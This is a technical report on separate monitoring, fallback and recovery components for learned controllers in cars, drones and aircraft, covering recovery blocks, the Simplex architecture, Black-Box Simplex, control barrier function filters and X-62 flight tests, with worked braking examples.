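# Separate monitoring, fallback and recovery for learned controllers

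## Why a learned controller is given separate safety components

A learned controller is a program that steers a machine, such as a car, a drone or a robot arm, and that gets its behaviour from training on data instead of from rules written by engineers. Most are neural networks. They can do tasks that nobody knows how to program by hand, such as driving in city traffic, but nobody can predict what a trained network will do in every situation it may meet. Engineers therefore often add separate components that watch the controller, override it when it is about to cause harm, and bring the machine to a safe state. This practice is older than the current wave of machine learning. It comes from dependable computing, the branch of engineering concerned with getting acceptable service from systems that contain mistakes.

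In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) built a small simulation in which a single neural network turns sensor data into driving commands for a car. A separate program uses its own lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. The program triggers emergency braking if the car comes closer to an obstacle than the minimum safe distance and the network fails to brake. It cannot observe the network's internal workings, so it can react only to hazardous actions, not to faults inside the network.

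In this report, the network is the primary controller, the component that does the task. The lidar program is a monitor, because it checks at run time whether the primary controller is about to cause harm. The monitor and its control of the brakes together form a guard, and the braking manoeuvre is the fallback.

The primary controller has to reach a destination, obey traffic law and give a tolerably smooth ride, while the safety components have to detect trouble, handle it and recover afterwards. In this car, detection takes little more than a distance measurement. Handling the trouble takes brakes and enough time to use them. The researchers enabled the braking two seconds before each crash, and a car at the simulated top speed of 50 km/h covers about 28 metres in that time. The study does not cover recovery, because each run ends once the car has avoided the collision. A real car would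 then be stopped in a traffic lane and would need a way to start driving again.

### Faults, errors and failures

Dependability engineers distinguish between failures, faults and errors. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) defines a failure as a departure from the system's specified or expected behaviour. A fault is the broken component, or the mistake in design or implementation, that causes a failure. An error comes between the fault and the failure, and is an incorrect value or configuration in the system's internal state.

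The March 2018 collision in Arizona, in which an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian walking a bicycle, involved a fault, an error and a failure. The fault was in the priority scheme the car used to combine its cameras, radars and lidar, which preferred first one sensor system and then another. The error was in the car's local model, its current picture of its surroundings. Radar detected the victim 5.6 seconds before impact and classified her as a vehicle. Over the following seconds the lidar's classification changed between "vehicle", "other", "bicycle" and "unknown", and the object tracker never established a trajectory for her. The failure was the collision. The system was therefore in error for more than five seconds before it failed, and a monitor has to work within an interval like that one.

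Repairing an error is also different from repairing a fault. *Development of Software Fault-Tolerance Techniques* (Melliar-Smith, 1983), a report for NASA, gives the example of a database, where correcting the wrong entries repairs the error and replacing the program that wrote them repairs the fault. Most systems must repair errors to keep running but can often put off repairing the fault. Similarly, a guarded car's network can't be retrained in two seconds, but the guard may still get the car out of the situation that the network created.

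Bloomfield and Rushby arrange these terms in a model with four states: OK, error, safe failure and unsafe failure. A fault takes the system from OK to error, and fault avoidance aims to prevent this through rigorous design. Fault tolerance returns the system from error to OK before it fails. If fault tolerance does not succeed, failure management aims to make the failure safe and recoverable. For example, a defective train stops and staff take it out of service. Even after an unsafe failure such as a train crash, the system can return to OK, at considerable loss, for instance through a revision of the signalling system. Bloomfield and Rushby call this last route resilience and note that it offers little where a single failure would be irreversible.

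Emergency braking in the simulated car probably counts as safe failure, because nobody gets hurt but the car stops doing its task. A guard that steered around the obstacle and let the trip continue would be closer to fault tolerance, but it would need much more information about the road.

### Recovery blocks and the idealised component

In the 1970s, software researchers at Newcastle gave definite form to the idea of separating ordinary work from handling faults. Hardware engineers already used redundancy to guard against components wearing out, but a second copy of a program would repeat any design mistakes left in the first. In *System Structure for Software Fault Tolerance*, first published in 1975, Randell (1978) addressed these mistakes with the recovery block, as Randell and Xu (2025) recall in *Looking Back on Recovery Blocks and Conversations*.

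A recovery block contains a primary routine, an acceptance test and one or more alternates, which do the same job in a different and preferably simpler way. In Melliar-Smith's description, the primary routine runs first and the acceptance test examines its result. If the result passes, the program moves on and ignores the alternates. If the result fails, or the routine crashes or exceeds its time limit, the system restores the state from before the primary routine began and runs the next alternate. If the last alternate also fails, the whole block fails, and any recovery block that encloses it tries an alternate of its own.

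The acceptance test need not establish that a result is correct. Melliar-Smith's example is a block that sorts a list of numbers. Its test checks that the output is in order and has the same sum as the input, because checking that the output contains exactly the same items would take more work. A faulty routine that turned the list 4, 1 into 2, 3 would pass. Someone has to choose how strict the test should be, as with every monitor for a learned controller.

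A computer can easily restore an earlier state if it stores the value of each variable before overwriting it. de Lemos (2006) calls this backward recovery and contrasts it with forward recovery, in which the system acts to correct its current state. A car at speed can use only forward recovery. Its fallback must start from wherever the primary controller has left the car, which may already be too close to an obstacle to stop.

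Melliar-Smith credits NASA staff with another use for recovery blocks, and the reasoning is very close to the modern case for guarding a learned controller. Suppose engineers validate a simple flight-control program and its acceptance test at great expense. The program is safe but gives a rough ride or burns too much fuel, so the manufacturer will want to improve it, and each improvement may introduce new mistakes. With a recovery block, the engineers can install the improved version as the primary routine and keep the validated one as the alternate. They can then change the improved version as often as they like. The Simplex architecture, which switches from an unverified controller to a verified one, uses the same idea.

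Anderson and Lee's idealised fault-tolerant component, which de Lemos dates to 1981, applies the separation to every component of a system, giving each one part for normal behaviour and another for abnormal behaviour. A component that receives a request either provides the service or returns an exception, a signal that something is wrong. *An Idealized Fault-Tolerant Architectural Component* distinguishes three kinds of exception. An interface exception means that the request was invalid. An internal exception stays within the component, whose abnormal part tries to correct the error so that normal work can resume. If that fails, the component sends a failure exception, which passes the problem to the component that made the request.

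In an invented example, a braking unit would raise an interface exception if it received a command for negative braking force. If one of its two hydraulic circuits lost pressure, it would raise an internal exception and handle it by using the other circuit. If both lost pressure, it would raise a failure exception, and the vehicle as a whole would have to respond. According to Randell, these distinctions make it easy to identify which part of a system is responsible for coping with which kind of fault.

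### What testing can establish

Learned controllers need separate safety components because, for the most demanding uses, engineers cannot test a controller enough to trust it on its own. Aviation rules, for example, require that catastrophic failures be so unlikely that none is expected in the total operational life of all aircraft of a type. Bloomfield and Rushby put that life at 10⁸ to 10⁹ flights averaging 90 minutes, which gives a tolerable rate of about one failure in 10⁹ hours.

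Now suppose that engineers know nothing about a system except that it has run for n hours without failing. If every constant failure rate seemed equally plausible beforehand, the chance that the system will run for another m hours without failing is

n / (n + m).

When m equals n, this probability is one half, so a 50% chance of surviving the next 10⁹ hours requires 10⁹ hours of testing without a failure, or around 115,000 years. Testing 1,000 copies at once would still take more than a century. A more realistic 10,000 hours of testing without a failure would give about a one in 100,000 chance of surviving a further 10⁹ hours.

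American drivers have a little over ten fatal accidents per billion miles. Bloomfield and Rushby think a target 100 or even 1,000 times better than that is plausible for driverless cars, which would bring them to the level of commercial aircraft or beyond it. They doubt that the public would accept a target of one death per billion miles, which at an average of 30 miles per hour allows one death in about 33 million hours.

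Aircraft can be certified because their engineers examine the design and construction until they have strong grounds for believing that the system contains few or no faults. Bloomfield and Rushby report that if the engineers are 95 percent confident that it contains none, n hours of faultless testing support a prediction of roughly 10n more faultless hours. A new aircraft type with a small fleet may need assurance for only 10⁵ hours in its first year, so 10⁴ hours of testing are enough to begin with. Each year's experience then helps to justify the next year of operation.

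This argument depends entirely on the prior confidence, which comes from understanding how the system works. A trained network does not provide that understanding. Researchers have linked some learned concepts to groups of artificial neurons, but Bloomfield and Rushby judge that this is still some way from what assurance requires.

### Where to place the trust

Bloomfield and Rushby name two broad responses. Under the dependability view, designers trust the learned component as little as possible and guard it with simpler components, ideally of conventional design. Under the trustworthiness view, they try to assure the learned component itself. Bloomfield and Rushby's later position paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), calls these "safe use of AI" and "safe AI", and argues firmly for the first.

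The best reason for the dependability view is that it lets engineers base the argument for safety mainly on components they can assure. For example, a drone might count as safe as long as it stays within a certain portion of airspace. A conventional navigation system can locate the drone, and a conventional guidance system can turn it back at the boundary. Neither contains any machine learning, so engineers can assure both by established methods, however strangely the network flying the drone behaves. The assurance case (the structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough for its use) then requires only weak assumptions about the network.

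Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019) set out the other programme in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*. They divide the life of a learned component into data management, model learning, model verification and model deployment, and ask what evidence engineers can gather at each stage to show that the component is safe. During verification, for example, engineers test the network on data kept apart from the training set, and may also try to prove mathematically that it has certain properties. Deployment includes monitoring the component in operation, so this programme can include guards.

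The strongest argument against relying on a separate guard is that the guard also has to perceive its surroundings. The drone's guard needs only a position, but a car's guard needs information about pedestrians, junctions and oncoming traffic, and conventional software can build only a crude picture of these. A simple collision detector with emergency braking covers only part of the danger. A study of 5.9 million accidents by human drivers sorted them into 37 categories, which include hazards other than forward collisions. Tests by the American Automobile Association found existing emergency braking systems somewhat effective against rear-end collisions and not at all effective against sideways collisions at intersections. A guard that can detect more will probably use machine learning itself, and someone then has to show that this learned part is safe too.

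Bloomfield and Rushby treat the two views as ends of a spectrum and concede that many systems need both. They object that the methods for assuring neural networks are not yet good enough. Guarantees that small changes in the input will not flip a network's output have scaled only to relatively simple systems, not to the object detector of a self-driving car. Even if they did scale, they would not show that the detector perceives accurately. For the fenced-in drone, the dependability view seems clearly right. For a car in mixed traffic, engineers must choose between a guard they can verify but that misses hazards or brakes too crudely, and one that detects hazards better but that they cannot fully verify.

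### Coverage and the hoped-for saving

How much a guard helps depends on its coverage, the share of hazardous situations created by the primary controller that the guard detects and averts. Terrosi and colleagues measure it as the number of crashes that the monitor prevents, divided by the number that would happen without it. A monitor that sees the obstacle but brakes too late gets no credit. The simple estimate of safety is then

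accident rate = hazard rate × (1 − coverage).

Suppose a primary controller creates a hazardous situation once in 10,000 hours, and the guard prevents 99.9 percent of these situations from becoming accidents. The estimated accident rate is then one in ten million hours. Demonstrating that rate directly would take tens of millions of hours of driving. Estimating the hazard rate and the share of hazards the guard averts separately might take tens of thousands of hours on the road and several thousand simulated hazards. If that share depended only on the guard, engineers could measure it once, then remeasure only the hazard rate as they improved the primary controller.

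Melliar-Smith's analysis of recovery blocks gives a formula of the same form. For a block with no nested blocks, the probability of an undetected error is approximately f × g, where f is the chance that a routine produces an error and g is the chance that the acceptance test misses it. Adding routines beyond the second has almost no effect on this probability, but a better acceptance test lowers it in proportion to g. The derivation assumes that routines and tests fail independently, which Melliar-Smith calls unrealistic for some faults. For instance, a misunderstanding in the specification can affect both a routine and its test. He concluded that recovery blocks alone would not make flight-control software reliable enough, though they could protect an already reliable program while engineers modified it.

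The estimate for guarded controllers leaves out accidents that the guard causes, as when a false alarm makes the car brake hard and another vehicle hits it from behind. Coverage also doesn't count false alarms, so a guard that never let the car move would score perfectly. Terrosi and colleagues call the whole shortcut illusory because coverage depends on which hazards the primary controller creates, and retraining can change that mix.

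## Switching from the learned controller to a trusted one

In principle, engineers need not remeasure a guard's coverage after every change to the primary controller if the guard switches to the fallback while the fallback can still recover the machine from anything the primary controller might do next. The Simplex architecture is the best-known design of this kind.

Simplex began as a way to upgrade control software while the system was running. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998) described it in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* and demonstrated it on plasma-enhanced chemical vapour deposition, a standard process in making semiconductors. Sha (2001) presented the approach more generally in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* and questioned the common belief that diverse software is robust. Crenshaw (2008) describes Simplex as a technique for combining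 two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of the first and gains the features of the second.

The architecture consists of an advanced controller, a baseline controller and a decision module. The advanced controller is the primary controller and can have any design, including a neural network. The baseline controller is the fallback, which engineers keep simple enough to verify. The decision module is the guard and chooses which controller's command goes to the machine.

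Unlike the acceptance test of a recovery block, the decision module has to judge a command before the machine carries it out.

### What happens in each control period

A digital controller issues one command per control period, which often lasts a fraction of a second. Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025), in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, give the procedure as an algorithm. In each period:

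1. The decision module reads the current state of the machine, such as its position and speed.
2. Both controllers read the same state, and each proposes a command.
3. The decision module uses a model of the machine to compute every state that the primary controller's command could lead to by the end of the period.
4. If the fallback could keep the machine safe from all of those states, the decision module forwards the primary controller's command. Otherwise it forwards the fallback's command.
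5. The machine carries out the command, and the next period begins.

So if the fallback can keep the machine safe at the start of a period, it can still do so at the end, whichever command the machine executed. The same reasoning applies to every later period. It requires a correct model, a correct fallback and accurate information about the current state, but no knowledge of how the primary controller works.

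In this version, the primary controller regains control as soon as one of its commands passes the check. Neural Simplex, a variant for neural controllers, has its own rules for switching back. Simplex replaces the whole command, whereas action filters change it only as much as safety requires.

### Safe, recoverable and trigger sets

*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) defines three sets of states that determine when a guard has to act. Its example is a mobile network in which a learned controller balances the load between cells, but the definitions also apply to other machines.

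- The safe set contains the states in which no harm is occurring. In the network, no cell is overloaded.
- The recoverable set contains the states from which the fallback, with the limited force it has, can bring the system back to normal without leaving the safe set.
- The trigger set is the set within which the monitor stays quiet. The monitor hands control to the fallback once the state has left it.

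The trigger set has to lie within the recoverable set, which lies within the safe set. Al-Eryani calls it a common error to treat the recoverable set and the safe set as the same. For example, a car 5 metres from a wall and moving towards it at 15 m/s is in the safe set, because it has not hit anything. But if its brakes slow it by 6 m/s², it will hit the wall at 12.8 m/s. A monitor that switches only at the edge of the safe set will be too late in such a case, however accurate its sensors are.

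The gap between the two sets depends on how strong the fallback is. In one of Al-Eryani's configurations, a deviation from the target load grows by about 8 percent per step without correction. In a simplified version with a single cell, where a deviation of 1 means overload, a fallback that can remove 0.08 per step can hold the load at the edge of the safe set, so the two sets coincide. A fallback that can remove only 0.04 per step cannot stop a deviation above 0.5 from growing.

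### A braking car

Suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle at 15 m/s (54 km/h). The fallback brakes at 6 m/s², the control period is 0.1 seconds, and the primary controller may accelerate at up to 3 m/s². A car braking at rate b from speed v stops in a distance of v² / (2b), which here is 225 / 12 = 18.75 metres. The recoverable set contains every state in which the obstacle is at least that far away.

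The decision module cannot wait until the distance has shrunk to 18.75 metres, because it acts only once per period and the primary controller may accelerate in between. With a control period T and acceleration a, the fallback has to take over if the distance is less than

vT + ½aT² + (v + aT)² / (2b).

The first two terms add up to 1.515 metres, the distance the car covers in one more period of acceleration. The last term is 19.51 metres, the stopping distance from its new speed of 15.3 m/s. The switch must therefore come at about 21.0 metres.

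Now suppose that the decision module checks only whether the car can stop from its current position. When the obstacle is 19 metres away, the car can stop with 25 centimetres to spare, so the primary controller keeps control for another period and accelerates. At the next check, the obstacle is 17.5 metres away and the car is moving at 15.3 m/s. The fallback brakes, but the car hits the obstacle at about 4.9 m/s, or 18 km/h.

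The margin depends heavily on the control period. With a period of 0.01 seconds, the switch could happen as late as about 19.0 metres, while with a period of 0.5 seconds it would have to happen at 30.6 metres. A decision module that takes longer to calculate therefore has to intervene earlier. The margin also depends on what information the decision module has about the next command. If that information shows that the primary controller is only holding the car's speed, the car needs 1.5 + 18.75 = 20.25 metres, and the primary controller can keep control a little longer.

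*Compiling Spatial Certificates into Temporal Contracts for Latency-Aware Control* (2026) expresses the margin in time instead of distance. Its scheduler calls the fallback once the remaining certified time is one sampling interval or less. Engineers must verify beforehand that the fallback works from every state where the switch can happen. For the car under full acceleration, exactly 0.1 seconds remain at the 21.0-metre point. The guarantee also assumes that the switch is instantaneous. If the car's brakes took 0.2 seconds to respond, the switch would have to come at least 3 metres earlier.

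### Computing the recoverable set

The car's recoverable set can be written as one formula because the car has only two state variables, distance and speed, and its brakes slow it at a steady rate. For most machines, engineers have to approximate the set by computation.

Backward reachability starts from the states to avoid and works back in time. For the car, the states to avoid are those in which it touches the obstacle while still moving. One period earlier, under full braking, the car was a little further away and a little faster. The computation adds those earlier states, then the ones before them, until it finds no more. The result is every state from which braking ends in a collision, and the rest of the safe set is recoverable.

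The computation can also start from a small set of states in which the fallback can certainly hold the machine, and work backward to collect the states that lead into it. *On Enlarging Backward Reachable Sets via Zonotopic Set Membership*, by Han, Rizaldi and colleagues, uses such backward reachable sets for linear systems to enlarge the estimated region of attraction, the set of states from which a controller brings the system to its resting point.

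A Lyapunov function can replace this step-by-step computation. It assigns each state a number V, which is zero at the target state, positive everywhere else, and never rises while the fallback is in control. If V is at or below some limit c when the fallback takes over, it therefore stays at or below c. If all the states with V up to c are safe, they are also all recoverable, so engineers look for the largest such c. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2013) use a similar idea in their description of Simplex, where the high-performance controller may have any design but must keep the machine within the trusted controller's maximum stability region.

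Ordinary Lyapunov conditions establish that the system will recover eventually, which may not be soon enough. Adhikary and Dey (2026), in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, therefore require V to shrink by at least a fixed fraction α in each period. With α = 0.1, for example, V falls below a tenth of its starting value within 22 periods. They use the quadratic function V = xᵀPx, where x is the state and P a matrix. For a linear system the requirement then becomes

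(A − BK)ᵀP(A − BK) < (1 − α)P.

Here A describes how the state changes by itself, B how commands affect it, and K how the fallback chooses its commands.

All these methods become harder to use as the number of state variables grows. If a computation divides each variable into 100 intervals, the car's two variables give 10,000 cells. Adding the obstacle's speed and the grip of the road brings this to 100 million, and a machine with 16 variables would need 10³². A quadratic Lyapunov function avoids the grid, but it describes an ellipsoid, which may fit the safe set badly. A circle fills 79 percent of the square around it, while a ten-dimensional ball fills only about 0.25 percent of the cube around it. The region that engineers can prove recoverable may therefore leave out much of the recoverable set.

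Yang, Islam and colleagues use barrier certificates, which are related to Lyapunov functions. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) also uses them. A barrier certificate describes a boundary around the unsafe states that the system cannot cross while the fallback is in control. Adhikary and Dey point out that finding a suitable barrier function is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case.

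Reachability tools usually enclose the possible states in simple shapes such as boxes. These shapes must cover every state the system can reach, so they also include some it cannot, and this excess builds up over time. Maderbacher and colleagues describe a trade-off in which simple shapes make the recoverable set too small and complex ones make the computation too difficult. A set that is too small is still safe, but the decision module then overrides the primary controller unnecessarily.

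In *Switching Controllers Based on Neural Networks Estimates of Stability Regions*, Ferreira and Krogh (1998) used neural networks to estimate stability regions and choose a controller in each period. They gave conditions under which the whole system is stable and applied the method to level control of a submerged vessel. The drawback is that the decision module then contains a learned component too.

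All these methods also depend on the model of the machine. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn in *RSimplex* that Simplex may not work after a physical failure, because the failure can change the dynamics that engineers designed it for. If worn brakes slowed the example car at only 3 m/s², switching at 21.0 metres would still end in a collision at about 9.9 m/s.

Unexpected conditions can make the fallback fail in the same way. In a simulation by Al-Eryani, an attacker added real traffic to the mobile network. The fallback handled two additional sessions per period but failed at five, even though the monitor had accurate load measurements and switched correctly. Al-Eryani mainly studies false measurements, which can prevent the monitor from switching at all.

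### Black-Box Simplex

For a linear system with linear safety limits, engineers can derive both a fallback and a decision module by solving a matrix inequality. No such direct method exists for nonlinear systems. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes this lack as a barrier to wider use of Simplex. CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, which are machines controlled by software. In the paper's design, the fallback needs no verification and may even be wrong, because the decision module checks each of the fallback's plans before relying on it.

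A plan is a sequence of commands. It counts as permanently safe if the machine stays within its safety limits while carrying out the sequence and then repeating the last command forever. A car's plan could be to brake to a standstill and stay there. Fast aircraft cannot stop in the air, but they could fly in circles that do not cross. Each control period has five steps:

1. The primary controller proposes one command.
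2. The fallback produces a plan that begins with this command and then tries to bring the machine to safety.
3. The decision module checks the plan. If the plan is permanently safe, it replaces the one in store. Otherwise the old plan stays.
4. The decision module takes the first command from the stored plan and sends it to the machine. If only one command is left, that command also stays in store.
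5. The machine carries out the command.

The braking car is again 21.1 metres from the obstacle. The primary controller proposes to accelerate, and the fallback adds full braking from the next period on. In the simulation the car stops after 21.02 metres, so the decision module accepts the plan and the car accelerates. One period later the obstacle is 19.59 metres away, and a plan with another period of acceleration would need 21.8 metres to stop the car. The decision module rejects it and follows the stored plan, which now consists only of braking. The car stops about 8 centimetres short of the obstacle. The decision module has applied the same 21.0-metre limit as before, although nobody computed a recoverable set in advance.

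The switching is provably safe because the machine starts with a permanently safe plan and the decision module replaces that plan only with another permanently safe one. Every command the module sends therefore belongs to a safe plan, whatever the two controllers produce.

This proof would also hold for a decision module that rejected every new plan, so Mehmood and colleagues add a theorem about transparency. The primary controller stays in control throughout if each of its commands leaves some permanently safe plan available, the fallback always finds one, and the decision module accepts every permanently safe plan. An imperfect fallback will sometimes miss such a plan, and the decision module will then override a harmless command.

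Mehmood and colleagues tested the design in two sets of simulations. In the first, robots start on a circle and must reach the opposite side. Both controllers choose commands by solving an optimisation problem, and the researchers limited the number of iterations so that the controllers would sometimes produce unsafe commands. With twelve robots, the decision module rejected the proposed plan ten times. All the robots reached their targets and stayed at least 1.724 units apart, above the permitted minimum of 1.7.

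The second set uses a flight model of the F-16 fighter with 16 state variables per aircraft. The fallback comes from a neural-network version of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The networks compress a very large lookup table. The system was designed for two aircraft, but here each aircraft runs it against all the others.

| Aircraft | Closest approach, neural networks alone | Closest approach, Black-Box Simplex |
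|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | collision | 1,500.5 ft |

The decision module required a separation of 1,500 feet. In aviation, anything under 500 feet counts as a near mid-air collision. Both systems were safe in the four-aircraft case, but Black-Box Simplex let the aircraft stay much closer to their direct routes. The 15-aircraft case has 240 state variables, far more than a grid could handle. However, the half-foot margin in that case is meaningful only because the decision module used the same flight model as the simulation. On real aircraft, the required separation would have to allow for errors in the model.

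Mehmood, Bak and colleagues acknowledge in *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* that the main drawback is a more complex decision module. Engineers no longer have to verify the fallback, but they have to trust the software that checks its plans. That software also has to be fast. If it runs out of time, the machine follows the stored plan, so slow computation reduces performance but not safety.

For deterministic systems, one simulation per plan is enough. On a laptop, the F-16 simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time per aircraft. If the laptop simulated 15 aircraft one after another, it could simulate only about the next seven seconds of flight within the two-second control period. Seven seconds may not be long enough for the aircraft to fly clear of each other.

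Under uncertainty, the decision module has to compute all the states that a plan might lead to. This took about 2 milliseconds for seven robots with linear dynamics and 28 state variables in total, but Mehmood and colleagues consider it currently intractable for large nonlinear systems.

A stored plan is also a fixed list of commands, without the feedback that lets a conventional fallback correct its course. Over twelve steps of 0.3 seconds, an error of 0.1 in a robot's velocity adds 0.36 to the error in its position.

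### Synthesising the switching logic

Other researchers keep a verified fallback and use software to generate the decision module. Kloos and Majumdar, in *Supervisor Synthesis for Controller Upgrades*, studied how to design a supervisor that switches from a new controller back to the old one. Maderbacher and colleagues object that many papers on Simplex assume a verified fallback and a correct switching rule. Their software computes the recoverable set from models of the machine and the fallback, then derives the switching rule from that set.

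The software starts from a set of states and collects every state the fallback leads to from them, until it finds no new ones. If all the collected states are safe, they form a recoverable set, because the fallback never leaves them. This set is often much smaller than it could be, so the software enlarges it during operation. When the primary controller proposes a command that leads outside the set, the software checks whether the fallback would also be safe from there. If so, it adds the new states to the set. Otherwise, it looks for a patch, a short series of commands that leads back into the set, and adds the patch to the fallback.

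In a small example, a quantity x has to stay between −3 and 8, and the primary controller tries to keep it as high as possible. The initial recoverable set runs from −1 to 2, and one extension raises its upper limit to 4. When x is at 6, the original fallback would let it rise past 8. A patch of two downward commands brings x back to 4, and a second repair extends the set to 8.

Maderbacher and colleagues also simulated a racing car on the Spielberg and Silverstone circuits, with a fallback that steers to the centre line and stops. On a desktop computer, computing the initial set took about 20 minutes, each extension took less than a second, and the check in each period took about 10 milliseconds. The first lap needed many extensions, but later laps settled at around 40 each. A retrained primary controller might visit different states and need new extensions, but the car would stay safe in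 the meantime because the fallback takes over wherever a proof is missing.

The researchers could also make each extension cover more ground by increasing the size setting, at the risk that the proof would fail. Over 7.5 laps, increasing the setting from 0.25 to 1.0 reduced the number of extensions from 2,945 to 803 but raised the number of fallback interventions from 123 to 268.

Repairs take much longer than extensions. Ten laps with repairs took 4 hours of computing for Spielberg and 18 for Silverstone, so Maderbacher and colleagues recommend making repairs in a simulator before deployment. These times would probably be longer for a real car, because the model lets the car change speed instantly and so gives it no stopping distance. In the braking example, stopping distance accounted for the whole difference between the safe set and the recoverable set.

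## Filtering the controller's actions, and when the guarantee holds for any controller

A Simplex decision module either forwards the primary controller's command or replaces it with the fallback's. An action filter is a guard that can also adjust the command. It searches for the safe command closest to the proposed one, so the primary controller keeps as much influence as safety permits. Engineers build such filters from control barrier functions, from short-term planning, or from a precomputed table of permitted actions.

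### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function h gives each state a number, which is zero or more inside the set the machine must not leave and negative outside it. For the braking car, a suitable function is the distance that would be left over after an emergency stop:

h = d − v² / (2b).

Here d is the distance to the obstacle, v the speed and b the braking rate of 6 m/s². At 20 metres and 15 m/s, h is 20 − 18.75 = 1.25 metres.

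The filter has to keep h from falling below zero. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace the idea to Nagumo, who showed in the 1940s that a system stays in such a set exactly when h never decreases at the set's boundary. Some later methods did not allow h to decrease anywhere, which would stop the car from approaching the obstacle at all. The modern condition lets h fall, but more and more slowly as it gets close to zero:

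L_f h(x) + L_g h(x) u ≥ −γ h(x).

The left side is the rate at which h changes in state x. L_f h is the part due to the machine's own motion, and L_g h times u is the part due to the command u. The constant γ limits how quickly h may shrink. The general version replaces γh with any strictly increasing function of h that is zero at zero. If h starts above zero and always satisfies the inequality, it can at worst decay exponentially, so it never becomes negative.

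The filter then solves a small optimisation problem in each control period:

minimise ½ ‖u − k(x)‖² subject to L_f h(x) + L_g h(x) u ≥ −γ h(x),

where k(x) is the primary controller's command. This is a quadratic program, because the quantity to minimise is a square and the constraint is linear in u. Computers solve such problems quickly. If k(x) already satisfies the constraint, the filter leaves it alone.

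For the car, u is the acceleration, and the constraint simplifies to

u ≤ −b + bγh / v.

With γ = 10 per second, the limit at 20 metres is −6 + 5 = −1 m/s². If the primary controller's command is to hold speed, the filter brakes at 1 m/s². A Simplex switch would reject the same command and brake at the full 6 m/s². If the primary controller were already braking at 2 m/s², neither the filter nor the switch would change its command.

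If the primary controller keeps proposing to hold its speed, the gentle braking lasts only one control period of 0.1 seconds. By then the obstacle is 18.505 metres away and the car needs 18.501 metres to stop, so the filter has to brake almost fully. A smaller γ spreads the braking out but makes the filter intervene earlier. With γ = 1, the filter starts to brake 33.75 metres from the obstacle, 15 metres before the last point at which the car could stop in time, and reaches about 3.4 m/s² after one second.

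Too large a γ is dangerous because the inequality assumes that the filter updates its command continuously. With γ = 20, the limit at 20 metres is +4 m/s², so the filter would let the primary controller accelerate at its maximum of 3 m/s² for a whole period. The car would then hit the obstacle at about 3.5 m/s despite full braking.

### Where the barrier comes from, and what can go wrong

The distance d itself is unsuitable as the barrier function because its rate of change is −v, which the current command does not affect, and because in many states with a positive d the brakes can no longer prevent a collision. Ames and colleagues describe a construction that avoids both problems. Engineers choose an emergency manoeuvre, such as rapid deceleration, follow it from each state, and take the smallest safety margin along the way as the value of h at that state. For the car, this gives exactly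 the formula above.

So the filter depends on the recoverable set just as a Simplex switch does, and that set is no easier to compute here. Engineers can approximate h by simulating the manoeuvre, but the quadratic program also requires the slope of h in every direction, which takes a lot of computation when there are many variables.

Actuator limits also matter once the program is running. Quadratic programs of this kind came out of work on adaptive cruise control, in which a car has to keep its distance with limited braking force. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, made the safe distance a hard constraint and the driver's chosen speed a soft one that the program may violate with a penalty. This gives safety priority over performance, but the safety constraint can still conflict with the braking limit. Mousavi,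 Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, note that the program may then have no solution. If a sensor error let the example car get within 18 metres at 15 m/s, the constraint would require braking at 9 m/s², but the car can brake at only 6 m/s². For linear systems, Mousavi and colleagues derive conditions under which a solution always exists.

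A filter can keep a machine safe but prevent it from doing its job. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) characterises undesired equilibria (states where the machine gets stuck), unbounded trajectories (paths on which it drifts away) and limit cycles (loops that it repeats). Suppose a robot's target lies directly behind a pillar. The primary controller keeps steering straight at it, the filter removes the forward motion, and the robot stands in front of the pillar indefinitely.

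### A filter on a fighter jet

The best evidence that such filters work outside simulation probably comes from aviation. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in September 2024 on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter. A human pilot took the place of the primary controller and tried to break the limits.

The filter in these tests does not solve a quadratic program. It mixes the pilot's command with that of a backup manoeuvre, a 180-degree turn at constant altitude:

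command = (1 − λ) × pilot + λ × backup, with λ = e^(−βh).

Far from the limits, h is large, λ is close to zero and the pilot has full control. At the edge of the recoverable set, λ is one and only the backup's command takes effect. The method does not need the slope of h, which makes it practical for an aircraft, but it changes commands that were already safe. With β = 1 per metre, it would raise the example car's proposed braking rate at 20 metres from 2 m/s² to 3.1 m/s².

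The researchers report success on all 14 test points, over five flights. The aircraft stayed between a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet and did not cross the boundary of its permitted airspace, even when the pilot rolled hard towards it. However, the g-force exceeded its limits by fractions of a g, because the filter capped the commanded g-force and modelled the aircraft's response as a simple lag, whereas the real aircraft overshot. The aircraft also bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, and the filter began to act relatively far from the floor.

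Singletary and colleagues could have reduced the bobbing by giving the pilot less authority near the limits, but chose not to. The tests show that a filter with a crude model of the aircraft, a point mass with eight state variables, can work on a real jet with an uncooperative pilot. Fourteen test points are too few to learn much about rare failures.

### Predictive safety filters

The predictive safety filter in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) searches in each period for a plan of N commands. The plan must keep all states and commands within their limits and end in a terminal set, a small region where engineers already have a controller that keeps the machine safe. Among all such plans, the filter chooses the one whose first command is closest to the primary controller's proposal, and it sends that command to the machine. A predictive safety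 filter does not need a barrier function for the whole range of operation.

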